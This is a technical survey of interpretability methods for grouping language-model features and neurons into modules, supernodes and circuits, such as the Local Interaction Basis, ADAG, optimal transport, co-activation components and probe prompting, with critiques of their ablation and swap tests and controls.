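Suppose that features A1 and A2 in one layer both feed feature B in the next, that C1 and C2 both feed D, and that there are no other links. Community detection searches for groups with many internal links, so it returns {A1, A2, B} and {C1, C2, D}, with a modularity of 0.5. Each of these groups, or modules, contains a whole pathway. A1 and A2 have the same role, but there is no link between them. A method that compares the features' links would pair A1 with A2 and C1 with C2, and leave B and D on their own, even though this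 division has a modularity of −0.25.

### Modules in a new basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, looked for modules without using an autoencoder. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so a suitable change of coordinates could reveal all the features. They found the coordinates using information about later layers. Chughtai and Bushnaq later argued that a single layer's activations lack this information.

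The team first ran PCA on each layer's activations, dropped the directions that hardly vary, and rescaled the others to equal variance. For every data point, they then computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each feature in the next layer changes with each direction in the current one. They stacked these tables and applied a singular value decomposition, which yields new directions ordered by how strongly they affect the next layer. They dropped the directions with no effect and scaled the rest by the size of their effect. Since each layer's directions depend on the features of the next, the team worked backwards from the output.

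The strength of a link comes from integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual activations:

$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z=\alpha f(x)} d\alpha, \qquad E_{ij} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\big[A_{ij}(x)^2\big]}$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the value of feature $j$ on input $x$, and $F_i$ is the function that computes feature $i$ of the next layer. The team squared the attributions before averaging them because a link worth +3 on one input and −3 on another would otherwise average to zero. With squaring, its strength is 3. But squaring removes the sign, so the graph does not distinguish a feature that promotes its target from one that suppresses it.

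The Leiden algorithm then searched for modules, using $\log(E_{ij}/\epsilon)$ as the weight of each edge. The constant $\epsilon$ is the size of the smallest edge required for the network to stay accurate. An edge ten times that size gets a weight of 2.3 and one a hundred times that size gets 4.6, so a few very strong edges cannot dominate the result.

One test used small transformers that add two numbers modulo 113. Earlier research had found that such networks represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so good modules would contain one frequency each. In the simplest of five networks, the modules mostly contained one frequency each after the team lowered the resolution to 0.5. The other networks gave less clear results, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the modularity step was unreliable. The change of basis worked better. Across the five networks, PCA kept about 14 directions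 in the middle layer that seemed irrelevant to the output, compared with 3 in the new basis.

The method worked better on small image classifiers. In one of them, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. A single direction in each layer accounted for most of the network's ability to tell animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. The true category explained only 54% of the variance along that single direction. Replacing each image's value with the average for its true category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. The network therefore uses the direction to make this distinction, and much of the remaining variance was noise that reduced accuracy.

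The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others the team examined were hard to interpret. For example, one direction's strongest activations were mostly on "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain its moderate activations. Removing 80–95% of the edges raised the loss only modestly, but PCA did almost as well, and the team found no evidence of modules.

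They suspect that their assumption about the number of features was wrong. If a layer has more features than dimensions, each direction in the new basis mixes several features and has the links of all of them. This would make the graph dense even if the true features formed distinct modules. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether language models are modular.

### Attribution graphs and grouping by hand

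Circuit tracing does not make that assumption, since a transcoder can have far more features than the layer has dimensions. Each attribution graph also describes a single prompt rather than an average over a dataset. This makes the links exact under the frozen attention patterns, but the graph may have millions of edges even for a short text.

Cutting this down requires a measure of how much each node matters to the output through all possible paths. Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

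$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

contains the total influence of each node on every other. The matrix $A$ covers direct links, $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, and so on. Suppose that an output receives +3 from feature M and −1 from feature N, and that M receives equal amounts from feature S and from a token. M's share of the output is 0.75, and S's share of M is 0.5, so S has an influence of 0.375 on the output although no edge connects them.

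Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with substantial direct or indirect influence on the output. How much to prune is subjective. A completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features and tokens that are still in the graph. For one acronym prompt, the default setting leaves 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, a looser setting leaves 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, and a stricter one leaves 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

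Because influence uses absolute values, pruning can keep a feature that suppresses the output. But a feature that other features have turned off is missing from the graph, because only active features become nodes. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known entities suppress a set of "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan would require adding those suppressed features by hand, because no grouping of the default graph could reveal them.

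Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people merge features into supernodes. Each merged node is a feature at a particular position, so a feature that fires on two words can appear in two supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other, which is a condition on modules, and to affect later nodes in the same direction, which concerns shared roles. In the example at the start of this section, A1 and A2 would satisfy only the second requirement.

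Supernodes also compensate for features that are narrower than the idea a person has in mind. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promotes "during" does so only in some contexts, and larger transcoders have narrower features. A person who wants a single "say 'during'" unit has to assemble it from several features, probably different ones on different prompts. This makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

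The choice of transcoder groups some features before anyone looks at the graph. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produces a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with features in layer 1, because one feature can write to many layers. This makes the graph much easier to read, but it also removes an interaction in which Copenhagen features and Denmark features reinforce each other in turn. If the model really computes this way, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

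Ameisen and colleagues did not measure whether their supernodes are coherent and left readers to judge. They did test the links between features. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. This is good evidence that the graph is a guide to which features affect each other, but many different groupings are compatible with the same links.

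Their work on addition suggests that grouping by eye can go wrong even in simple cases. Working from ordinary text examples, the researchers mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one of the "ends in 5" features that it feeds, because both occur just before a 5. They noticed the mistake because they could run all 10,000 two-digit sums and plot when each feature fired, but there is no comparable complete set of inputs for features about refusal or grief.

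### Comparing causes and effects together

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process of tracing the circuit, grouping its parts and describing the groups. It uses the model's own MLP neurons rather than autoencoder features, because earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that neuron circuits can be about as sparse as feature circuits. The grouping method would work equally well on features.

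They first trace the circuit for each prompt in a dataset. A neuron stays in the circuit if its attribution to the five highest logits is at least 0.5% of their sum. They compute the gradients with the attention patterns held fixed, as in circuit tracing.

The grouping then compares two vectors per neuron and prompt, which together form the neuron's attribution profile. If $f$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ the embedding of token $i$, and $\ell_j$ the logit of candidate output $j$, then

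$$\mathrm{Attr}(f) = \left(x_i\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)_{i=1}^{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Contrib}(f) = \left(f\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial f}\right)_{j=1}^{m}$$

The input vector, $\mathrm{Attr}$, divides the neuron's activation among the words of the prompt. The contribution vector, $\mathrm{Contrib}$, lists how much the neuron adds to each candidate output. For example, on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a neuron at the last position might get most of its activation from "Dallas" and add to the outputs "Austin" and "Texas".

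A record of where the neuron fires would not show this, because the word that matters is several positions earlier. To measure how common such cases are, Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and computed input vectors on ordinary web text. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. More than half of the time, the bottom-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position than the prediction. The usual display of top examples and promoted tokens covers only what happens near the token where a unit fires.

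In later layers, the largest share of the attribution goes to the special first token, where massive activations also occur. The profiles exclude this token, so a late neuron's input vector describes only how a minority of its attribution is divided among the remaining words.

For two neurons $i$ and $j$ in context $c$, let $a_c$ be the cosine similarity of their input vectors and $b_c$ that of their contribution vectors. The method replaces negative values with zero, giving $a_c^+$ and $b_c^+$, and takes the harmonic mean. It then averages over the set $C_{ij}$ of contexts in which both neurons survive pruning:

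$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c\in C_{ij}}\frac{2\,a_c^+\,b_c^+}{a_c^+ + b_c^+}$$

If there is no such context, the score is 0. The harmonic mean is close to the smaller of its two values, so a pair needs both similar causes and similar effects to score well:

| Similarity of inputs | Similarity of contributions | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean after clamping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
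| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |

If two neurons depend on the same words but have nearly unrelated effects, the arithmetic mean of their similarity scores is 0.5, the same as for a pair that is moderately similar in both respects. The harmonic mean is 0.18, and it drops to zero if their effects are even slightly opposed.

The score would be too low to group feature P with Q or with R, although both groupings seemed reasonable in the first section. P and Q both fire in recipes but promote different things, with a contribution similarity of 0.22. If their input similarity is 0.9, their score is 0.35. P and R both promote digits, with a contribution similarity of 0.99, but P fires in recipes and R in timetables. If their input similarity is 0.1 in the few contexts they share, their score is 0.18. The score is therefore useful for finding groups with a single role from input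 to output, but the contribution vectors alone are better for finding out what makes the model write a digit.

### The effect of shared contexts

The comparison is restricted to shared contexts because an input vector has one entry per word of a particular prompt, so input vectors from different prompts are not directly comparable. To share a context, both neurons must survive pruning, which is a stricter condition than firing. Two neurons that fire together on every prompt do not share a context if one of them never matters to the output.

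Still, the restriction makes the result depend on content. Suppose one neuron helps retrieve "Texas" when a question mentions Dallas, and another helps retrieve "California" when a question mentions Los Angeles. The neurons have the same function for different states, but if each survives pruning only on questions about its own state, they share no context. Their score is then 0, the same as if they had been compared and had nothing in common.

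The 64 clusters that Arora and colleagues found for a set of questions about state capitals fit this pattern. Many of the clusters correspond to a single place and have labels such as "Dallas Texas", "Los Angeles California" and "Las Vegas Nevada". Others, such as "capital city first token", cover the whole dataset, presumably because their neurons matter for most of the questions. As a result, recalling a state appears as a collection of topics, while naming a capital appears as a single role. Part of that difference may be real, since neurons for different states do respond to different words, but we can't determine from the score how much of it comes from the missing comparisons.

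Rare pairs have the opposite problem. Two neurons that share only one context and score 0.9 there get a final score of 0.9. A pair that averages 0.6 over fifty shared contexts ranks below them, although the evidence for it is far stronger. A standard remedy is to shrink scores that are based on little data, for example by multiplying each by $n/(n+5)$, where $n$ is the number of shared contexts. The rare pair would then score 0.15 and the common pair 0.55. This would reduce the noise, but it would also make the grouping depend even more on how often neurons appear together, and so on the content of the prompts.

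Researchers can avoid this dilemma in a dataset built from a template, which ordinary text lacks. For example, every question about capitals contains a city and has a correct capital and a correct state. A researcher could compute how much of a neuron's activation comes from "the city" and how much the neuron contributes to "the correct capital", whichever city and capital those are. Vectors of these values are comparable across prompts, so the Texas and California neurons could then turn out to be alike.

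A simpler check would be to replace every positive score with 1, cluster again, and compute the adjusted mutual information between the old and new groups. This would measure how much the shared contexts determine the groups. If the groups barely changed, the cosines would have added little beyond information about which neurons matter on the same prompts.

### How well the automatic groups work

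The method turns the scores into groups by spectral clustering, with the number of groups chosen by hand. The team judged the results by three measures. The silhouette score, defined earlier, is higher when members of a group have similar profiles. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean, is lower when groups are of similar size. The last measure is the share of pairs within a group whose contributions have opposite signs on every output, and it should be as low as possible. With 64 groups on the capitals questions, some of the results were:

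| Method | Variation in size | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmonic mean, normalised | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Arithmetic mean, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Arithmetic mean, unnormalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the joined vectors | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

"Normalised" means that the clustering algorithm allows for how strongly each neuron is linked to all the others. Without this, it tends to split off a few loosely linked neurons and leave one huge group, which is bound to contain some opposing pairs of neurons. Most of the improvement in the last column comes from normalisation. With it, switching from the arithmetic to the harmonic mean lowers the share of opposing pairs only from 0.5% to 0.0%.

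The measures also depend on the method. A pair with opposite signs on every output has a negative contribution similarity, so the harmonic mean sets its score to zero by design. The silhouette score uses the same profiles that produced the groups, yet it reaches only 0.19 out of a maximum of 1, so the groups are not clearly separated. Balanced groups are convenient to read, but there is no reason to expect a model's mechanisms to all involve the same number of neurons.

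Interventions are a better test. On the Dallas question, the model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" cluster to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting the "capital city first token" cluster to zero made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. On a question about Sacramento, the same change made it answer "California" with a probability of 87.1%, so the cluster has a similar role for more than one state. Setting most of the other clusters to zero one at a time had little effect.

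The pipeline also generates descriptions automatically. A language model proposes a description of each group from its averaged vectors. A language model then tries to predict the vectors from the description alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. On eight groups that people had put together earlier for the Dallas question, automatic descriptions of the inputs scored 0.774, about the same as an expert's 0.779. Automatic descriptions of the contributions scored 0.812, much higher than the expert's 0.648. However, the automatic scores are the best of 20 attempts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and scored the descriptions of contributions, so the scoring may favour its own phrasing.

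A harder case was a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous medical advice. The user is in a hurry, has five pills left over, and complains that the model's earlier advice was ridiculous. Arora and colleagues traced over 150 variants of the prompt and formed 20 clusters. They then removed or doubled the activations of each cluster on the original prompt and had a language model judge 50 responses. Without any change, 28% of the responses were harmful. These are the five clusters they list:

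| Cluster label | Correlation with harm across variants | Harmful if removed | Harmful if doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The clusters in the first two rows behave as their labels and correlations predict. The word "pills" drives the "safety redirect" cluster, and without that cluster the model gives harmful advice most of the time. This is a considerable success for an automatic method, since nobody specified which neurons to look for.

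The clusters do affect the output, but for three of the five, the effect contradicts what a reader would infer from the label, the correlation or both. Removing the "medication safety deflection" cluster eliminated harmful responses, and doubling it made them somewhat more common, even though the cluster is more active on safer variants. The "urgent medication reminders" cluster had the same effects, and the team suggests that it supports following instructions in general. Removing the "unsafe pill advice" cluster doubled the rate of harm. Even when features have similar profiles at their normal activation, changing the group by a large amount may not have a simple effect.

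### Grouping by meaning and applying the groups to circuits

A researcher can also compute groups from what features fire on and then use them to simplify a circuit. Cao and colleagues do this with the single semantic distance mentioned in the first section. They represent each feature by the 500 tokens on which it fires most strongly. Each token $p$ gets a weight equal to its share of the feature's activation on those tokens. It also gets a position $z_p$, which consists of the network's activation vectors at that token from all layers, joined end to end. The distance between features $i$ and $j$ is the least total work needed to move one set of weights onto the other:

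$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,\|z_p - z_q\|$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount of weight moved from token $p$ to token $q$. The amounts moved out of $p$ must add up to the first feature's weight on $p$, and the amounts moved into $q$ must add up to the second feature's weight on $q$. If one feature has half its weight at 0 and half at 4 on a line, and another has half at 1 and half at 4, the distance is 0.5, because half the weight moves one unit. Two features that share no tokens have a Jaccard similarity of 0, but this distance between them can still be small if their tokens are similar. A clustering algorithm then merges the closest features until it reaches the number of groups the researchers chose.

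The positions contain activations from late layers, so they reflect how the model processes each token and not just the text. But each position describes a token rather than a feature, so two features that fire on the same 500 tokens in the same proportions have a distance of zero, even if one promotes "yes" and the other "no". The method would merge them into a supernode whose members' effects cancel, a case that ADAG's clamping rules out.

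To test the supernodes, Cao and colleagues built circuits for 200 prompts by attribution. A language model wrote a caption for half of the features sampled from each supernode. It then had to pick out the other half from a mixture with an equal number of outsiders, so guessing should be right about half the time:

| Grouping based on | Gemma 2 2B, 50 features | GPT-2, 50 features | Gemma 2 2B, 200 features | GPT-2, 200 features |
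| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic optimal transport | 0.605 | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.737 |
| Cosine of decoder directions | 0.519 | 0.690 | 0.552 | 0.718 |
| A language model's captions | 0.582 | 0.654 | – | – |
| Attribution between features | 0.503 | 0.639 | 0.527 | 0.654 |

Optimal transport scores best or ties for best in every column, and it always beats attribution. But the test measures whether one caption can describe the texts that activate a group's features. Attribution treats two features as close when one contributes to the other, so its groups should resemble modules. A correct module for the Dallas question would contain features for Dallas, for Texas and for saying "Austin", and a caption that fits some of them would poorly predict when the others fire. Attribution could therefore score low on this test and still describe the circuit well.

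The language model in the third row wrote a caption for each feature and then clustered the captions. It was competitive on small circuits, but the larger ones did not fit into its context window. Since the captions come from the texts that activate the features, its groups are not based on what each feature affects.

The instructions given to such a model can narrow the groups further. If the prompt forbade groups for grammatical or structural patterns, features for brackets, line breaks or plural nouns would be left out, even where they carry out the computation, and a circuit that closes an HTML tag would appear to have no parts worth naming. The rule would exclude the features that Smith found marking nouns as singular or plural. It would also exclude several of the groups that Cao and colleagues present as their most consistent, which detect opening brackets, apostrophes and the ends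 of HTML tags.

The team clustered the features of many similar circuits and found that some features repeatedly ended up in the same supernode. They take this as a sign that these features have the same functional role. However, the distance between two features comes from a fixed collection of texts, so it is the same in every circuit, and only the other features around them change. That alone should make the same features group together repeatedly, so the repetition does not add evidence about function.

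On the Dallas question, the automatic supernodes resembled a set that people had made by hand and published online. People also rely heavily on the texts that activate a feature when they group features by hand, so the resemblance may only mean that both methods used similar information.

The method can distinguish between features within the same topic. For features that respond to sums of two digits, Cao and colleagues plotted activations on all 100 possible sums, and volunteers judged which method had found the best match for each feature. Optimal transport did clearly better than the other methods. It could distinguish a feature for "the first number is 5" from other arithmetic features, whereas a label such as "mathematics" would cover them all. With only 100 possible sums, a full record of activations shows exactly which ones activate a feature, but not how the feature affects later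 computation.

### Measuring how far the groupings agree

Comparing semantic and circuit groupings fairly requires grouping the same features both ways. The caption test doesn't make this comparison because it scores each grouping separately, so two groupings could get the same score whether they agree completely or hardly at all. ADAG compares only different ways of clustering the same attribution profiles, none of which groups the neurons by when they fire.

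A direct comparison could cluster the features from one set of pruned circuits by co-activation, by optimal transport and by attribution profiles, with the same number of groups each time. Adjusted mutual information would measure the agreement between each pair of groupings. Features in the same layer tend to have similar activation rates and similar routes to the output, so two groupings could agree because both partly sort features by layer. Shuffling the labels only among features with the same layer and similar activation rates would give a null distribution that accounts for this.

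It would also help to compare co-activation with the input vectors and the contribution vectors separately. Co-activation should agree best with the input vectors in the earliest layers, where nearby tokens largely explain why a neuron fires. Its agreement with the contribution vectors is harder to predict. Arora and colleagues report that neurons with similar input vectors often have opposite contributions, and they designed their score around this observation. If the same is true of autoencoder features, many features that fire on the same texts will push the output in opposite directions.

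## Changing groups of features to test what they do

If features that fire on the same texts often push the output in opposite directions, a group of such features may have no consistent effect. Researchers can check this by changing the group's features together while the model runs and comparing the result with the effect expected from the grouping.

Researchers can ablate a group of features, or amplify it by raising its activations above their normal level. They can also swap two groups by ablating one and amplifying the other. For example, a researcher asks the model for the capital of China, ablates the features for China and amplifies the features for Nigeria. If the model answers "Abuja", the two groups carry the identity of the country in a form that later layers can use.

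The expected effect of changing a group of features depends on how they were grouped. If the features fire on texts about China, changing them should affect only answers about China, but the direction of the effect can't be predicted from the grouping. If the group is a module, changing its early members should change its later ones. If the members share a role, each should move the same outputs in the same direction, so changing half of the group should have the same effect, but weaker.

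Suppose four features fire on "China" and contribute +2, +2, −2 and −2 to the logit of "Beijing". If their effects add, removing all four leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only the positive pair lowers it by 4 and removing only the negative pair raises it by 4. If the contributions are instead +3, +1, 0 and 0, removing all four lowers the logit by 4 even though two of the features have no effect. Testing only the whole group can therefore miss real effects or attribute an effect to features that have none.

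### What a fair comparison requires

A large enough change to almost any set of features will disturb the output, so researchers need a control. The simplest is a random group with the same number of features from each layer. But random features may have little influence on the output for that prompt, so another control matches the tested group's total influence. Researchers rank the features in an attribution graph by their influence on the output and take them from the top until their total influence equals that of the tested group.

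The controls can differ greatly in size. If the tested group has 40 features with an influence of 0.001 each, two features with an influence of 0.02 each would match its total of 0.04. A random control would have 40 features but perhaps far less total influence. The group could beat both controls merely because it has both many features and substantial total influence.

Researchers also choose whether to freeze the attention patterns during the experiment. The attribution graph already treats these patterns as fixed, so freezing them guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment. If the patterns can change, a correct prediction is stronger evidence for the graph, but a wrong one may be due to an effect that the graph leaves out.

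### Modules found by co-activation

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested groups of co-activating features in Gemma 2 2B. They used public autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. A typical prompt gave the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and ended with "The capital city of China is". For each prompt, the team kept the features that ranked among the five strongest at any token. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, then dropped every feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus. They treated each set of features that remained connected as a component.

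When the team ablated the components one at a time, usually only two or three per prompt had a large effect. They then chose components by hand from these, some for concepts, such as countries and words, and some for relations, such as "capital" or "French translation". Before ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% on the China prompt. Without the China component, its top answers were other capitals, "Madrid", "Warsaw" and "Rome". Without the capital component, it had no clear answer, and "China" and "Beijing" were both among the most likely words.

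The team then asked similar questions in a new format without examples, and swapped components. A swap succeeded if the model gave the answer that fitted the amplified component:

| Task | Swapping the concept | Swapping the relation | Swapping both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

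For countries, the results in the larger Gemma 2 9B were similar, at 93%, 97% and 92%. Verbs were much harder. When Deng and colleagues asked for the past tense of "break" and "hide" while amplifying the component for "sink", the model answered "sought" and "slid". They suggest that this component may represent words beginning with "s".

Automatic labels alone would not have revealed these groups. No component from the prompts about Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain, and some components for "beautiful" contained features described as being about Scotland.

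As a baseline, the team repeated the country experiment with only the most influential feature for each concept or relation. This succeeded in 83% of concept swaps, 83% of relation swaps and 75% of combined swaps. Using the full components raised these success rates by 10 to 15 percentage points, but one feature was enough for most swaps.

The country components were also fairly specific. Removing them left accuracy at 100% for verbs and for questions about other countries and facts, and at 93% for translation. Removing the verb components lowered accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

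Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer, as do all the components for words and verbs. The China component continues through nearly all layers, while the Nigeria component is concentrated in the early and middle layers. Most relation components lie in the last quarter to half of the network. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model represents concrete entities early and abstract relations late.

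A simpler explanation for at least part of this pattern could be the difference between reading the prompt and writing the answer, whether or not the relation is more abstract than the country. The word "China" appears in the prompt, so a first-layer feature can recognise it from the token's embedding, and Heap and colleagues' results suggest that even an untrained network would have features like that. A relation component that makes the model name a capital has to act on the answer, which the model forms in its later layers.

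### Why groups based on co-activation can pass

The example prompt has only about thirty tokens, and "China" is one of them. Two features that fire only on "China" in this prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, however strongly each one fires. A China component is therefore probably close to a layer-by-layer list of the strong and fairly rare features at that word.

Together, those features probably contain most of the information that distinguishes China from other countries at that position. Setting them all to zero at every layer removes that information from the residual stream. This would work even if the model did not use them as a unit, and even if many of them only detected a vector that an earlier layer had written. Amplifying the Nigeria component then supplies a different country's identity.

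At any one layer and position, changing a group affects later computation only through the group's total contribution to the stream,

$$v_S = \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Any other set of features with the same total would have exactly the same effect when removed. A successful swap is evidence that the model uses the vector $v_S$. It is not evidence that the model divides this vector into the same features as the autoencoder, or that each feature in the group has the same role.

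The links between features also do not show how the model gets from the question to the answer. Two features can only be linked if they fire at nearly the same positions, so the links miss the step where attention carries information from "China" to the final word. The components are therefore semantic groups with strong causal effects, but how information moves between them remains unknown.

The team chose components partly because ablating them had large and sensible effects, which made them more likely to pass later tests. But testing them on a new question format makes the result more convincing, because it rules out components that work only on the prompts used to find them.

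### Classifying features with probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, start from attribution graphs and use further prompts to group the features. They first published the method in November 2025 without interventions and added interventions in the June 2026 version. They use Gemma 2 2B and a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features.

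For a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes four or five probes, which are short sentences with similar wording and different content. One is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method records where each feature in the graph peaks on each probe, and assigns the feature to the first role in this list whose rule it meets:

| Role | Behaviour across the probes |
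| --- | --- |
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same single token in at least 80% of probes |
| Say X | Peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", in layer 7 or later |
| Relationship | Fires across much of the text without a sharp peak |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words, or lies in the earliest layers |

For example, the method labels one feature "Say (capital)" because, on the probes, it peaks on words that come shortly before "capital", including "the" and "as". In the Dallas prompt alone, the feature peaks on "is" and looks like a detector for that word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

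The rules assign even a "Say X" label by where a feature fires, not by its effect on the output, so the label is effectively a prediction about that effect. The four roles are a stable summary, since moving any of the main thresholds by 10% changed the roles of no more than 1.5% of features. They are also coarse, since clustering the same measurements without the rules suggested between 8 and 13 groups.

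The method placed 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas prompt's graph into eight supernodes. For these grouped features, Birardi and Paulo report the completeness score from circuit tracing and a replacement score, which is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that flows through them. The automatic groups scored 0.83 on completeness and 0.53 on replacement. A public handmade version, with 21 features in five supernodes, scored 0.70 on completeness and 0.30 on replacement.

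These scores depend on which features the groups include, but not on how the features are divided among the groups. Merging all eight supernodes into one, or shuffling the features between them, would leave both scores unchanged. The automatic version also contains over twenty times as many features, which makes high scores easier to reach.

For the same reason, the replacement and completeness scores don't show whether probe prompting or geometric clustering groups features better. An early write-up of the method compared it with clustering by cosine similarity of activations and with grouping by layer. It found almost no difference in either score, because all three groupings contained the same features. The probe-based groups had more consistent peak tokens, while the geometric clusters were often better separated. Each method did well on the kind of information it had used to form its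 groups, so neither result shows which grouping is closer to the model's computation. The June 2026 version has no geometric baseline and relies on swaps.

### The swap test and its controls

In the swap test, Birardi and Paulo suppress the features for one entity (the source) and amplify those for another (the target). They add a multiple of each feature's original contribution to the residual stream, by default −2 for source features and +20 for target features. If the original contribution is still in the stream, adding −2 times that amount leaves −1 times it, which reverses the feature's effect rather than just removing it. They let the attention patterns change.

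The groups correspond to three steps in each question. For capitals, these are the city in the prompt, its state and the capital. The authors tried all seven combinations of these steps and, where a swap failed, searched for a better strength. They counted a swap as successful if the target answer, or a distinctive word from it, appeared in the model's continuation:

| Questions | Pairs | All three steps, default strength | Best combination and strength for each pair | Random groups | Groups of equal influence |
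| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The figures in the fourth column are the best of many attempts, so they are higher than a single fixed procedure would give. One such procedure, changing only the state and the capital for every pair, succeeded in 43.6% of cases. The controls also had a search over strengths, but the random control had only three groups to choose from, and the influence-matched control had one per pair. This favours the labelled groups, although it could hardly explain a gap as large as the one for capitals. For painters, the influence-matched test covered only 56 pairs, and the difference from the labelled groups was not statistically significant.

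(The figures for random groups are not entirely consistent. On state capitals at the default strength, the paper gives a success rate of 4.6% in one table and 0.2% in another. Both are far below 31.4%.)

In a separate test with Dallas as the only target, the authors compared the automatic groups with the human-made ones and with a control, the 100 most influential features in the Dallas graph. The automatic groups redirected the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states, the human-made groups for 38, and the control for 6. An earlier version of the control was flawed. It succeeded for 69% of states because the procedure used the automatic labels to choose a subset of the features for each swap. Without the labels, the rate fell to 12%.

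Choosing the right subset therefore matters a lot. It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from the labels rather than from having seven attempts. A control that tried seven random subsets of the most influential features would help separate the two. Swaps using the human-made groups also amplified far fewer features, about 4 on average compared with 97 for the automatic groups.

Random groups almost never produced a chosen answer, but they suppressed the original one in 74–88% of cases, and in three of the four domains they did so more often than the labelled groups. The amplification at 20 times the normal strength may cause much of this disruption. Only suppressing the correct answer is therefore weak evidence about what a group does. The most convincing result in Deng and colleagues' study is that their swaps produced the specific answers predicted from the components.

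The swaps also exposed misleading labels. In one case, the authors tried to redirect a question about the founder of the company behind Windows towards Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, by amplifying a group of features labelled as Oculus. The model produced "Rift", the name of the company's headset, instead of the founder's name. The features did concern Oculus, but they promoted the name of its product.

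Changing only the features for the entity in the question worked poorly, with an average success rate of 4.8% over the four domains. The rate was 28.5% for features of the intermediate step and 24.7% for features of the answer. When a question leads from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, changing the city features may not change the later steps because the original city is still in the prompt, and later layers may already have used it by the time the new features take effect.

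### What an average circuit leaves out

Researchers often build a circuit by averaging attributions over many prompts and keeping the features with the highest averages. A 2025 experiment on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model shows how such a circuit can fail on particular prompts. The model saw a few examples of words with their first letters and then had to give the first letter of a word starting with "E". The score was

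$$m = \ell_{\text{E}} - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{c \neq \text{E}} \ell_c$$

where $\ell_c$ is the logit of letter $c$. Subtracting the average of the other 25 letters removes any effect that a feature has on letters in general. Each feature's attribution was its activation multiplied by the gradient of $m$, using an autoencoder with about 16,000 features for the residual stream at layer 5.

Across 5,000 prompts, two features had average attributions about ten times as large as any other feature's. A small circuit would naturally include only these two, but on about 20% of the prompts, a different feature had the highest attribution.

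Average attribution can hide features that matter on only a few prompts. As an invented example, suppose that feature A contributes 4 on 80 of 100 prompts and nothing on the other 20. On each of those 20, a different feature contributes 4. The average attribution is then 3.2 for A and 0.04 for each of the other 20 features. A circuit containing only A would recover 80% of the total effect and seem largely adequate, but it would recover nothing on those 20 prompts.

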